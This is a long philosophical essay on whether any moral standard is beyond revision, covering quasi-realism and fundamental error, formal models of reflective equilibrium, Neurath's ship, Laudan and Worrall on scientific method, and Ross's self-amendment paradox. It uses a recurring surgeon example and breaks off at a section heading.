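Andy Egan pressed this point in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007). He calls a belief *stable* if its holder would not abandon it after any change that she would regard as an improvement. His argument goes roughly like this:

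1. Other people can have moral beliefs that are stable and mistaken.
2. On Blackburn's account, a quasi-realist's own moral belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to abandon it.
3. If her belief is stable, no improvement would lead her to abandon it.
4. So she knows, before examining any of her moral beliefs, that none of them is both stable and mistaken.
5. She has no such guarantee about anyone else, so she must think herself immune to a kind of error that other people can make.

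*Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) illustrates the first step with the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula. This Caligula wants to make others suffer as much as possible, and no change that he would welcome would lead him to stop. The surgeon can say that he is wrong because she judges him by her own standards. But when she judges her own stable beliefs, she uses the standards that support them.

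Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two kinds of change. A belief is stable if it would survive every change that its holder would *regard* as an improvement. Blackburn says its truth is guaranteed only if it would survive every change that *is* an improvement. The surgeon might be so vain that she would never regard losing her vanity as an improvement. Her good opinion of ambition could then be stable but mistaken.

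The distinction is sound, but the surgeon has trouble applying it to herself. In 2015 Sebastian Köhler asked what state of mind she would be in if she thought one of her own beliefs was stable but might be mistaken. Blackburn cannot say that the surgeon suspects there is a moral fact she has missed, because he wants to explain talk of moral facts in terms of attitudes. If she worries that the belief would not survive changes she approves of, she doubts that it is stable.

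In his reply, Blackburn says that replacing a false belief with a true one is clearly an improvement. Beddor points out in *Fallibility for Expressivists* that this makes the account circular, because Blackburn set out to explain worries about error in terms of improvement but now needs the idea of error to say what an improvement is.

### Whether the asymmetry matters

In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, Ridge (2015) first makes the idea of stability more precise. A person might judge a series of changes by the standards she has now, the standards she will have at the end, or the standards she has at each stage. Ridge thinks Egan's argument needs the standards at each stage, because only those leave her no rational way to give up the belief.

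Ridge then argues that Egan overlooks the difference between what would happen and what could happen. Ridge is extremely confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he does not rule out that it would float. Similarly, the surgeon can believe that her opinion would survive every improvement while admitting a small chance that it would not. She contradicts herself only if she is *certain* that no possible improvement could change her mind and also says that she might be mistaken. Anyone that certain about a substantive moral question is already smug, whether or not she is an expressivist. Ridge is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good for its own sake, but he thinks it would be arrogant to give no weight to the arguments that nothing is good.

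This removes the contradiction for a modest person, but Bex-Priestley argues that a version of the asymmetry remains. Even if the surgeon isn't certain that any of her beliefs is stable, she can ask what would follow if one were. On Blackburn's account, she must accept that if it is stable, it is true. Someone who believes in independent moral facts need not accept this, because even her best reflection might not reach those facts.

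Bex-Priestley accepts the result and thinks it harmless. The surgeon doesn't know which of her beliefs are stable, so she can still doubt any of them. She is committed only to thinking that she could correct any mistake of hers in ways she would recognise as improvements. Bex-Priestley mentions two ways to avoid the asymmetry but adopts neither. Quasi-realists could hope that everyone's reflection would lead to the same judgments, or say that Caligula's judgments are true for him.

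This seems harmless for everyday moral thinking, but Caligula could say the same about his own stable beliefs. Bex-Priestley replies that the surgeon's confidence rests on qualities that make her a decent judge, which Caligula lacks, rather than on her being herself. But if the surgeon says that sympathy makes people better judges, Caligula will say that it makes them worse, and her preference for sympathy is one of the moral views in dispute. She can reasonably keep relying on it, but Caligula's standards give him no reason to agree. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) suggests that we can ease Egan's worry by treating smugness as a vice and asking what part it plays in moral conversation. The surgeon may learn from this how to treat people who disagree with her, even if the asymmetry remains.

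Beddor prefers to explain doubt without mentioning improvement. He describes Ava, who has written a term paper arguing that eating meat is wrong. She thinks that her belief might be mistaken even if it would survive idealisation. If being mistaken meant failing to survive idealisation, her thought would be incoherent, yet it seems perfectly sensible. Beddor says that Ava is simply less than certain. In symbols, she thinks that

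P(eating meat is not wrong | her belief survives idealisation) > 0

where P measures her confidence and the vertical line means "given that".

If a moral judgment is a kind of disapproval, expressivists then have to explain what it is to be more or less confident of one. Confidence can't be just the strength of the disapproval, because Ava might be completely sure that eating meat is slightly wrong, or half convinced that it is very wrong. Beddor explains the difference using plans to blame people. How wrong Ava thinks eating meat is depends on how severely she plans to blame people for it, and how sure she is depends on how strongly she holds the plan. If this works, people can doubt even the results of ideal reflection. It doesn't settle which kind of reflection they should trust, but Beddor was not trying to answer that.

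Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, keeps the link between error and improvement and describes the standards more exactly. Let x and y be two moral outlooks. We can write

x ≻ₛ y

to mean that x is better than y by the surgeon's lights. This holds when it follows from the non-moral facts together with her *higher-order norms*, which are her norms about which norms to accept. She inquires successfully when she moves to an outlook that is better by her own lights. Her higher-order norms are part of her outlook, so they may change as she goes. Gamester considers a hierarchy in which some highest norms govern all the others and nothing governs them, but he finds it unattractive. He prefers to let each higher-order norm answer to other higher-order norms.

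Gamester replies to Egan that some fundamental disagreements between reasonable outlooks have no determinate answer. If the surgeon puts patients first, an equally reasonable colleague puts discovery first, and no amount of reflection would change either of them, she need not think she can reach a truth that her colleague cannot. This removes the smugness between them. But the reply covers only reasonable outlooks, and the surgeon will not want to extend it to Caligula. She and Caligula would disagree about which outlooks are reasonable, so she has to rely on her own judgment to exclude his.

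## Reflective equilibrium and the weights it depends on

The surgeon rejects Caligula's outlook because of norms she would also be willing to revise. Reflective equilibrium seems to suit her because it lets people revise any of their judgments, principles and background beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the method with foundationalist theories, some of which treat part of our moral beliefs as beyond revision. The method appears to remove the need for a fixed standard, but a person whose judgment conflicts with a principle still needs some way to choose which to give up.

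### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium in 1955, before it had that name, to explain how people can justify rules of logic. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023) recounts his view that we justify a rule by showing that it agrees with the inferences we accept, and justify an inference by showing that it agrees with our rules. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous.

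His description leaves open what to do when we are unwilling to give up either. The surgeon is attached both to her rule against ambition and to her good opinion of the difficult operation she mastered. If she gives up the one she minds losing less, the strength of her attachments serves as a standard for revising her values.

Rawls brought the method into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His requirements for considered judgments exclude, for example, those people make when upset. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) mentions the philosopher Norman Daniels's complaint that some of these filters beg moral questions. Someone who thinks anger helps people notice injustice will not want to exclude angry judgments. Beisbart and Brun would instead use theories about where judgments come from to decide which to trust, and they think those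 theories need justifying too.

Daniels distinguished narrow from wide equilibrium. In a *narrow* equilibrium, a person's judgments about a topic fit her principles about it. In a *wide* equilibrium, both also have support from background theories, such as those about how surgeons acquire skill or what hospitals are for. In *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe the philosopher Manuel Cordes's example of how much background beliefs can matter. British law had a principle against reopening cases. After DNA testing arrived, the principle clashed with people's convictions about what courts should do, and Britain gave it up.

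People also use "reflective equilibrium" for two different states. According to *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, philosophers usually mean a temporary fit that new considerations may upset, while some other writers, including Yudkowsky, mean the stable state that someone would eventually reach, for example after considering all possible moral arguments. The surgeon might reach a temporary fit on Friday and lose it on Monday, when she meets a patient unlike any she has treated. Idealising subjectivists need something closer to the stable state.

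### A formal model

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into rules a computer can follow. Their model contains a finite list of sentences about a topic, the negation of each sentence, and the arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as her principles.

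Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. *Account* is high when her commitments match what follows from her theory. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles have many consequences. *Faithfulness* is high when she has kept most of the commitments she started with, and adding new ones does not lower it. If the list has n sentences, not counting negations, the measures are:

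A = 1 − (m/n)²

S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)²

F = 1 − (d/n)²

Here m is the total mismatch between her commitments and her theory. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to m, and each consequence of the theory that she has not accepted adds 0.3. The theory has p principles and q consequences, counting the principles themselves, and d is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or now denies. The *achievement function* combines the measures into one score:

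Z = aA + sS + fF

The weights a, s and f cannot be negative, and they add up to 1.

The person begins with her initial commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z. She then keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything, at which point she has reached a *fixed point*. A *global optimum* is a combination of theory and commitments with the highest possible Z, given her initial commitments. If her commitments in a global optimum are also exactly what follows from her theory, she is in *full equilibrium*.

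This is a model of narrow equilibrium, but Beisbart and colleagues point out that it can also cover background theories if we include arguments that are valid only given those theories.

One of their examples has seven sentences, which we can fill in for the surgeon. Five are her initial commitments: to visit patients before surgery, to take a routine case if the patient asks for her, to keep up her skills, to give rare cases priority, and to publish her results. The other two are possible principles. "Put patients first" implies that she should visit patients, take routine cases on request and keep up her skills, but rules out giving rare cases priority. "Advance surgery" implies that she should keep up her skills, give rare cases priority and publish her results, but rules out taking routine cases on request. Each principle rules out a commitment that the other implies, so no consistent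 theory can contain both.

Beisbart and colleagues set a at 0.35, s at 0.55 and f at 0.10. In the run they describe, the surgeon first chooses a theory with two principles, "Advance surgery" and "Visit patients before surgery". She then brings her commitments into line with it by giving up routine cases on request. Next she drops the visits from her theory, since one principle is more systematic than two, and then from her commitments, because her theory no longer implies them. She ends with no view about whether to visit patients. A random choice between equally good theories at the start could have led her to "Put patients first" instead, and the two end states have the same score.

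She gives up the visits by a narrow margin. Dropping that commitment raises account by 1/49 and lowers faithfulness by 3/49, so she drops it only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. Here it has 3.5 times the weight. If we moved 0.02 of the weight from systematicity to faithfulness, she would keep visiting her patients.

### Why the process halts and how well it works

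Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always reaches a fixed point. The proof is short:

1. At each step the person chooses the best available option, so Z never falls.
2. If her present option is among the best, she keeps it, so every change raises Z.
3. She therefore never returns to a combination she has left, since its Z would be lower.
4. A finite list of sentences allows only finitely many combinations, so she eventually runs out of changes.

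She can accept each sentence, deny it or have no view on it, so with seven sentences, for example, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments.

The proof assumes that Z, the sentences and the arguments all stay the same. A fixed point is therefore more like the surgeon's fit on Friday than a final stable state, because a new sentence could restart the process.

She may also stop before reaching the best combination, because at each step she changes only her theory or only her commitments. To see how often this happens, Beisbart and colleagues ran two sets of 500 simulations. In the first set, they used the seven-sentence example and the same weights but chose the initial commitments at random. Of the fixed points, 95% were global optima, and 75% of those were full equilibria. In the second set, they kept four chosen starting points and varied the weights at random, and 88% of the fixed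 points were global optima, of which 65% were full equilibria.

So the process is good at finding the highest-scoring combination, at least in a small example. But the weights partly determine which combination scores highest, so the surgeon cannot tell from these percentages whether she should want to reach that combination.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model on a wider range of examples. A rather low share of end states were full equilibria, and the results depended heavily on the weights and other settings. In two of the versions, people change one sentence at a time, as real people might. These versions reached global optima less often as the list of sentences grew, and real topics need long lists. Freivogel and Cacean mention a 25-sentence reconstruction of a famous article about runaway trolleys. Those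 sentences allow roughly 850 billion sets of commitments, too many for anyone to compare.

### How the weights choose the winner

To isolate the effect of the weights, suppose the surgeon can end up in one of two states. In state P, she keeps nearly all her initial judgments about particular patients but needs a long list of principles to cover them. In state Q, one principle covers most of her work, but she has had to give up many of those judgments.

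| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Z with weights 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State P** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| **State Q** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.815 | 0.59 |

With the first set of weights, Q's score is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.815, and Q wins easily. With the second set, which swaps the weights of systematicity and faithfulness, P wins by a larger margin. If account keeps its weight of 0.35, the two states tie when systematicity is weighted at 0.36. The surgeon's judgments, principles and beliefs about medicine are the same in both calculations.

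The weights are distinct from the surgeon's commitments, determine which commitments she keeps, and do not change when her commitments do. They are therefore a fixed meta-level inside a method that was supposed to have none. The rest of the scoring rule is also fixed, including the lower penalty for a consequence she has not yet accepted.

A defender of the composed view can reply that the weights stay fixed only because the model has no step for changing them. The surgeon wanted a single principle at thirty but not at fifty, and if that wish came from a love of order, her weights were formed from her first-order values and changed with them. The model shows that people need some weighting to settle conflicts, but not that they keep the same weighting for life.

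### Where the weights come from

Beisbart and colleagues consider several sources for the weights. Certain weights might be part of the method, and researchers could look for them by checking which ones give the results that supporters of the method expect. The right weights might also depend on the topic and the context. Or each person might set her own. The method would then fit many ways of changing one's mind but give little definite advice.

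Choosing weights because they give the expected results is much like reflective equilibrium, since it means adjusting a general rule to fit judgments about cases. If the surgeon is sure that nobody should stop visiting patients for the sake of a neater theory, she could reject any weights that lead her to stop. But then her judgment about visiting patients would be a standard for the weights.

For his simulations, Freivogel searched the whole range of weights for those that often led to full equilibrium. On average, 74% of the globally optimal fixed points were full equilibria when account had more weight than faithfulness, compared with 13% otherwise. This is a sensible way to choose settings for a simulation, but it gives the surgeon a reason to care less about her initial judgments only if she already wants full equilibrium more than she wants to keep them.

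Freivogel also suggests that people should choose weights to suit their purposes. If the surgeon is writing rules for trainees, who must remember them at three in the morning, she has a good reason to favour simple principles. If she is deciding how to live, she might reasonably accept more complicated ones. In both cases the weights depend on what she wants the principles for, which is usually a first-order matter.

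The philosopher Catherine Elgin includes standards among the things a person has to justify. Beisbart and Brun explain that, on her view, a person justifies a whole account of a subject, which contains commitments about how to evaluate claims as well as the claims themselves. Freivogel quotes Elgin's description of priorities as "second-order commitments about the value of retaining various first-order commitments". Scientists, for instance, ordinarily give evidence priority over elegance. Elgin thinks no commitment is absolutely unrevisable, so the surgeon could give up her preference for simple principles if it kept leading her to neglect people.

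Elgin also thinks our priorities are too rough to rank all our commitments. Two people may therefore reach equally good systems, one wider in scope and the other more precise. If she is right, exact weights like 0.35 make people's priorities look more definite than they are. Beisbart and Brun adopt much of her account but leave open whether people can revise the goals that drive the process.

### Bringing the weights into equilibrium

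If the surgeon follows Elgin and tries to bring her weights into equilibrium with everything else, she needs some judgments about weights, a rule for changing them, and a way to tell whether a change is an improvement.

She might judge a set of weights by the state it leads to, but she needs weights to judge that state, and if she uses the set she is testing, it will pass. In the invented example, the weights 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 lead her to Q, which is better than P by those weights, while the weights 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55 lead her to P, which is better than Q by those weights. Whenever a set of weights leads her to the state with the highest Z by those weights, no other set can lead her to a state that scores higher by them. Any such set is therefore reflectively stable, and she learns nothing from its passing the test. A set could fail only if the process stopped short of the best state and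 other weights led her to a state that was better by the tested weights.

She could make the test harder by requiring the weights to fit her judgments about weights, such as the judgment that tidiness should never leave a patient worse off. She would then need a fourth measure for this kind of fit, and a weight for that measure. If she cannot revise that weight, she has a fixed standard after all. If she can, the same question arises about the standard she uses to revise it, much as it did for Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires.

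A similar problem arose when Freivogel and Cacean compared the four versions of the model. They looked at how well each version removed inconsistencies and reached global optima and full equilibrium. No version was best in every respect, and they concluded that researchers have to balance these criteria as well as the three original measures.

If the surgeon revises her weights, she also loses the guarantee that she will eventually stop revising them. Suppose that after a year with Q's single principle she misses the judgments she gave up, so she gives more weight to faithfulness and moves to P. Then she tires of P's long list of principles, gives more weight to systematicity and goes back to Q. Each move raises her score by the weights she has at the time, but she could go back and forth forever. She would avoid this if she chose her weights by some further measure that rose with every change,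 but that measure would be a fixed standard. Her weights might also settle as she gets older, without a fixed standard, but she would have no guarantee of that in advance.

The surgeon may be able to avoid choosing exact weights. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights give the same global optima from the same starting point, so does every average of those sets. She could therefore try the most extreme weights she takes seriously. If they all lead to Q, she can accept Q without deciding between them. In the invented example, with account at 0.35, she would only have to be confident that systematicity should get a weight above 0.36. She still needs at least a rough idea of which weights to take seriously.

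### The gambler's fallacy

In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected that people can bring bad reasoning into equilibrium. Many gamblers think that black becomes more likely after a run of red. A gambler might accept both this general rule and the particular inferences that follow from it. His rule and his inferences would fit together, so by Goodman's account he would be justified in using both.

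Beisbart and Brun reply that a justified belief need not be true. What someone is justified in believing depends on what else he has reason to believe, and no method can turn every starting point into a sensible result. They also rely on wide equilibrium, as Elgin does. If the gambler has good reason to accept probability theory, he has grounds to reject his rule. Some starting points may be so confused that people who begin from them never reach equilibrium, and so have not justified anything.

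This answer works well for gamblers. A gambler could keep his rule by rejecting probability theory, but he would then have trouble explaining how casinos make money. It is less clear what could correct basic values in the same way. Caligula can accept everything that doctors and psychologists know about pain and still want to cause it, so background theories may correct his methods without changing his aim.

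Beisbart and Brun have another possible reply to Caligula, because they do not think coherence is enough. They also require some commitments in the final state to have *independent credibility*, meaning there is some reason to believe them apart from how well they fit with the others. This would exclude Caligula if his delight in suffering gives him no reason to think suffering good. But he will say the same about the surgeon's sympathy. Beisbart and Brun leave it to more specific theories to determine which commitments have independent credibility, so the dispute with Caligula becomes a dispute about those theories.

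### Whether the method is too conservative

The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium seems to be only "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". If the surgeon starts with a low opinion of routine work, she may end up with a more orderly version of the same opinion.

According to Beisbart and Brun, people need some loyalty to their starting point. Otherwise, they could reach equilibrium by picking any theory and changing every judgment to match, but they would then have changed the subject. For example, a theory on which promises have no force would hardly be a theory of promises. But the method doesn't require people to change as little as possible. Background theories and the search for systematic principles can both give them reasons to revise judgments that were already consistent.

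Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested the objection with 11,250 simulation set-ups. He compared the formal model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of principles behind a person's initial commitments and fits the commitments to it. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise removes one at random. The model did better than these procedures at moving away from its starting point and removing inconsistencies, but only with certain weights, generally those that strongly favored account and systematicity.

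So Brandt's complaint is fair for some weights and not for others, as Beisbart and colleagues had expected. Someone who wants the method to correct prejudice can give faithfulness a low weight, but that weight applies to all her initial commitments, good and bad. In the seven-sentence example, faithfulness counted for so little that the surgeon stopped caring about visiting patients. To keep that commitment while dropping her prejudice against routine work, she would have to give the two different weights. Beisbart and colleagues say the model could easily include such weights, but the surgeon would need a reason to trust one commitment more than the other.

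### More than one equilibrium

Critics have also objected since the 1970s that people can reach different equilibria, and that a method with this result cannot justify any of them. Beisbart and Brun distinguish several ways people can diverge. People may have different goals, weights or background theories. They may have the same goals but start from different judgments. Or they may agree on all of these and still diverge, because they deal with conflicts in a different order or choose differently when two options are equally good.

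Computer simulations give some idea of how often people would diverge. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, generated 13,000 sets of arguments at random and ran the model from two starting points for each. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Of those, 10,440 led to only one, and the rest led to several because of ties. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs, or about 27%, both led to the same one. The process did make views more compatible, since 7% of the paired starting points were compatible, compared with 31% of the paired end points.

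The share of pairs that reached the same equilibrium again depended on the weights. It was 34% with weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, but only 15% with weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44.

Some critics fear that any view could be in equilibrium. Freivogel tried every possible starting point for each of 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only about 22 different equilibria, so most combinations of views were ruled out. Yet for every sentence, some starting points led to accepting it and others to denying it. If the surgeon wants to know only whether she may put research first, the method could support either answer, depending on where she starts.

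Beisbart and Brun think this is acceptable, because people with different evidence can be justified in believing different things. They compare it to quantum mechanics, where physicists have several rival theories of what happens during a measurement, each better in some respects. The comparison is reassuring if there is a fact that people have not yet found. It helps idealising subjectivists less, since they think a person's attitudes after reflection determine what is valuable for her. If the surgeon could have reached either of two equilibria, these subjectivists may again have to accept that there is no fact about which she should prefer.

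Path-dependence makes this problem worse for real people than for the model. At each step of the original model, a person compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments, so the order in which she considers them does not matter, and only ties can lead her down different paths. The surgeon has to consider her cases in some order, and she may judge her ambition more harshly if she starts with the frightened patient than if she starts with the operation she is proud of.

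She could talk to other people to make the result depend less on where she began. Brun, Betz and Beisbart report simulations by Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter in which groups were more likely to agree on a principle when their members communicated more. But a department full of ambitious surgeons might agree on a principle that makes them all look good. The philosopher Folke Tersman suggests that people should not start from judgments that equally competent people reject. This would make radically different equilibria less likely, but the surgeon would have fewer judgments to test her principles against, so she would more often find several principles that fit equally well.

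## Whether every standard can be revised

However many judgments the surgeon starts with, she has to rely on some while testing the others. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared this to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. Whenever they remove a beam, they must replace it at once, using the rest of the ship as support. *Otto Neurath, 1882–1945* quotes a version in which "the ship can be shaped entirely anew, but only by gradual reconstruction". Neurath was writing about science, and in *Protocol Sentences* he used the image to argue against the hope of building it from observation reports that nobody could doubt.

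Applied to values, the image means that the surgeon can replace any of her standards but not all of them at once, because she would have nothing left to judge the replacements by. She must keep some standard during each revision, but it doesn't follow that she must keep one particular standard through all of them. Similarly, a hospital that needs some surgeon on duty every week doesn't need the same one all year.

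The same mistake is easy to make about standards. Let K(s, r) mean that standard s stays in place during revision r. The sailors need only this:

∀r ∃s K(s, r)

In words, during every revision, some standard or other stays in place. The fixed view needs more:

∃s ∀r K(s, r)

On the fixed view, one and the same standard stays in place during every revision. To get from the sailors' claim to this view, one has to show that some standard is like a keel in this way. Zovko and Renić (2024) object in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* that shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in a dock, never at sea. That may be true of ships, but whether it is true of people depends on whether they have a standard they would need even while replacing it.

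### Laudan and Worrall on scientific method

Philosophers of science have argued about this because scientists have changed their methods as well as their theories. Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, recounts a dispute that began with Larry Laudan's book *Science and Values* (1984). According to Laudan, earlier philosophers had assumed a hierarchy in which scientists who disagree about facts appeal to shared methods, and scientists who disagree about methods appeal to shared aims. In this hierarchy, scientists who disagree about aims have nothing higher to appeal to.

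Laudan replaced the hierarchy with a network in which facts, methods and aims can each give scientists a reason to change the others. A discovery may show that a method does not achieve its aim, and the lack of any workable method may show that an aim is out of reach. Scientists can also criticise an aim for conflicting with the values implicit in their own practice.

John Worrall, reviewing the book in 1988, wrote that this model "collapses into relativism". He argued that if no principles of evaluation stay fixed, we can say only that science has progressed by the standards we happen to accept now. People with other standards could deny that it had progressed, and neither side would be mistaken.

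Drug trials make a good test of this claim. *The Laws of Scientific Change*, a textbook chapter, describes an invented series of sleeping pill trials. At first the researchers give a pill to people with insomnia and see whether they sleep better. Then they learn that diet, exercise and stress could explain the improvement, so they add a control group that gets no pill. Next they learn about the placebo effect, in which people improve because they believe they are getting treatment, so they give the control group sugar pills and don't tell participants who has the real ones. This makes the trial *blind*. Finally they learn that researchers who know which pills are real can accidentally give it away, so they keep this from the researchers too, which makes the trial *double-blind*.

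The chapter's general claim is that scientists adopt a new method only when it follows from theories and other methods they already accept. If so, nobody needs a standard from outside science to see why blind trials are better. A researcher who had always used the simplest kind of trial would have a reason to change after learning about the placebo effect. This fits Laudan's model well.

But Worrall can accept that trials have changed. In *Rationality and Methodological Change*, Abímbólá (2006) uses a distinction he finds in Worrall and others. *Broad* methodology depends on beliefs about the world and changes with them, while *narrow* methodology consists of formal principles for weighing evidence. One of Abímbólá's narrow principles is that a new theory must eventually explain everything its rival explained successfully. He thinks scientists have changed their broad methods to satisfy their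 narrow principles. In the sleeping pill trials, the constant principle might be to rule out other explanations before concluding that the pill worked. Each discovery then gave the researchers one more explanation to rule out.

This is a plausible reading of the trials, but the fact that a principle lasted through four of them doesn't show that nobody could ever revise it. The principle may also seem constant partly because it is vague. It doesn't specify which explanations deserve attention or how much evidence it takes to rule one out, and the researchers kept changing their minds about both.

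In 1989 Laudan replied that Worrall had misunderstood the relativist's challenge. Even if scientists had always used the same methods, a relativist could still ask what justified them. Doctors bled patients for centuries, but that long use did not justify the practice. But if we can show that blind trials are better than open ones for finding out whether pills work, then adopting them was progress even though the method changed.

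Worrall answered that the demand for justification never ends, so at some point we have to stop arguing and assert some basic principles of rationality. He cited Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise saying that it follows. When Achilles adds it, the Tortoise asks for a further premise to permit *that* step, and they never finish. People evidently have to make some inferences without first adding a premise that permits them. The habit of making such inferences is perhaps the best candidate for a fixed standard, but the surgeon relies on it equally when she argues for her ambition and when she argues against it.

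Laudan had a different way of stopping the regress. He treated each method as a claim that a certain means promotes a certain end, which scientists can test against the method's record. To compare records they need a further rule, roughly that if one method has consistently promoted an aim and its rivals have failed to, we should expect it to keep doing better. Laudan thought that philosophers with very different views of science could all accept this rule. Sankey points out that a sceptic can still ask what justifies it, but he thinks the mere possibility of asking again is no great threat. He also thinks the rule can be revised, since it depends on whether past experience is a reliable guide.

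Laudan and Worrall therefore disagree less than they seem to. Laudan saw no reason to think any particular rule was immune from revision, but he judged all other methods by a rule about track records. It is hard to see how scientists could discover that this rule was wrong. If they expected it to keep failing because it had failed in the past, they would be applying the same rule.

The surgeon can improve how she reflects much as the researchers improved their trials. If she regrets most of the resolutions she makes after a night on call, she can wait until she has slept before making them. If she suspects that the chance to publish a paper affects her choice of cases, she can ask a colleague to draw up the list without telling her which cases are rare. But these changes are improvements only relative to an aim she keeps, such as choosing cases by how much patients need her. A rule about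 track records doesn't help her decide whether to keep that aim.

Laudan's two ways of criticising aims help the surgeon a little more. If she wants every colleague to admire her, she may learn that nobody achieves this. But a more modest ambition would survive that criticism. Comparing it with the practice of surgery wouldn't rule it out either, because that practice includes both caring for patients and competing for distinction. Even the rule against unachievable aims can be questioned, because some people think a hopeless ideal is worth striving for.

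### Amending the amendment clause

Lawyers have a similar puzzle about constitutions, many of which contain a clause on how to amend them. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that such a clause cannot validly amend itself. Suppose a parliament uses its power to amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote to require three quarters from now on. We can set out its reasoning like this:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of parliament vote for it.
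2. Two thirds of parliament have voted for the rule that an amendment is valid if and only if three quarters vote for it.
3. So an amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of parliament vote for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which was supposed to give it its authority. Suber explains in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that, on Ross's view, people can therefore change an amendment clause only by illegal or extra-legal means. If judges and officials accept a change anyway, it is a "peaceful revolution". To solve this problem, Ross supposed that an unwritten, unchangeable rule underlies the written clause. Under this rule, roughly, people must obey the authority named in the clause until that authority names a successor, and then obey the successor.

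One reply is that the two voting rules hold at different times, so they never conflict. A defender of Ross could answer that the new rule still gets its authority from the old one, which no longer exists. But this objection seems too strict, because a manager's appointments usually stand after she retires.

Ross also doubted that a law could meaningfully refer to itself. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that some self-reference is harmless, as in the sentence "This sentence is in English". Suber agrees, and finds a more general answer in Hart's theory that the highest rules of a legal system depend on people accepting them. If a new amendment clause is law because officials accept it, rather than because it follows logically from the old clause, the contradiction need not prevent the change. Suber thinks the paradox remains, but that legal systems can function despite it.

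Ross's puzzle depends on the clause being the only lawful way to change the constitution. The surgeon has several standards and can usually judge one by another, so she rarely needs a standard to authorise its own replacement. Suppose, though, that her only rule for changing how she lives is to wait a week first. She waits a week, then replaces that rule with one to consult her old teacher. If she sincerely follows the new rule from then on, it is her rule, and no court can declare it invalid.

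On Hart's theory, officials' acceptance makes a constitution's highest rules law, even if they first accepted those rules because of a coup. But when the surgeon accepts a standard, that only makes it hers and doesn't give her a good reason to follow it.

A defender of the fixed view might prefer Ross's unwritten rule. Under it, the surgeon would follow her present standards until, by those standards, she should adopt others. She could keep this rule through every revision, but so could Caligula, and it would not favour her values over his.

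### Deciding how to decide

Economists face a related regress when they study people whose time and reasoning ability are limited. The surgeon can't work out the best operating list, so an economist might assume that she chooses the best *method* for drawing up a list. But choosing the best method may be harder than choosing the best list. If the economist assumes instead that she chooses the best method for choosing a method, the same problem arises again.

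Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress is harmless if we carry it far enough. The surgeon can choose among possible lists, among methods of choosing a list, among methods of choosing a method, and so on. Lipman continues the regress *transfinitely*, adding a level after all the finite ones and then more levels above that. He shows that this produces a model of how a person sees all her options, including every way of seeing them more clearly. For the surgeon, these might include thinking for another hour or asking a colleague. She has no further choice to make outside the model, so she must choose whatever looks best to her within it. An economist can therefore consistently describe someone with limited rationality as choosing the option she perceives as best.

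Lipman's result assumes that she can rank the options she perceives. If she wants to help as many patients as possible, she can judge lists, methods for drawing up lists and methods for choosing those methods by how well she thinks they serve that end. The regress is about how to pursue the end, so the result won't help her if she starts to wonder whether she should care so much about her patients.

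In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, the AI researcher Abram Demski proposes that an AI system should learn what people value, how to learn what they value, and so on upwards, without assuming a correct ranking at any level. People who train AI systems often use a *loss function*, which scores how badly a system is doing. If the score is a poor measure of what they want, a system that gets very good at improving it may do something quite different. Designers can instead make the system uncertain about what people value and let it learn, but they may also make mistakes when they specify how it should learn. Demski's system would therefore treat no level's loss function as perfect. Since people can comment explicitly on only a few levels, it would also have to apply what it learned at one level to others.

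People sometimes learn this way. Suppose the surgeon's old teacher tells her that she has talked herself into another rare case. That one remark might convince her that she chose the wrong case, that her reason for choosing it was an excuse, and that she should distrust reasons that occur to her just before a conference deadline.

She still has to decide how far a remark about one case should affect her general habits. She can learn to do this better, but she has to start with some way of doing it, and a colleague who started differently might learn something else from the same remark. Demski's proposal, like Elgin's account of revisable priorities, gives no standard permanent authority. But the proposal is a research goal and doesn't guarantee that people who start with different standards will come to agree.

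### Judging standards by themselves

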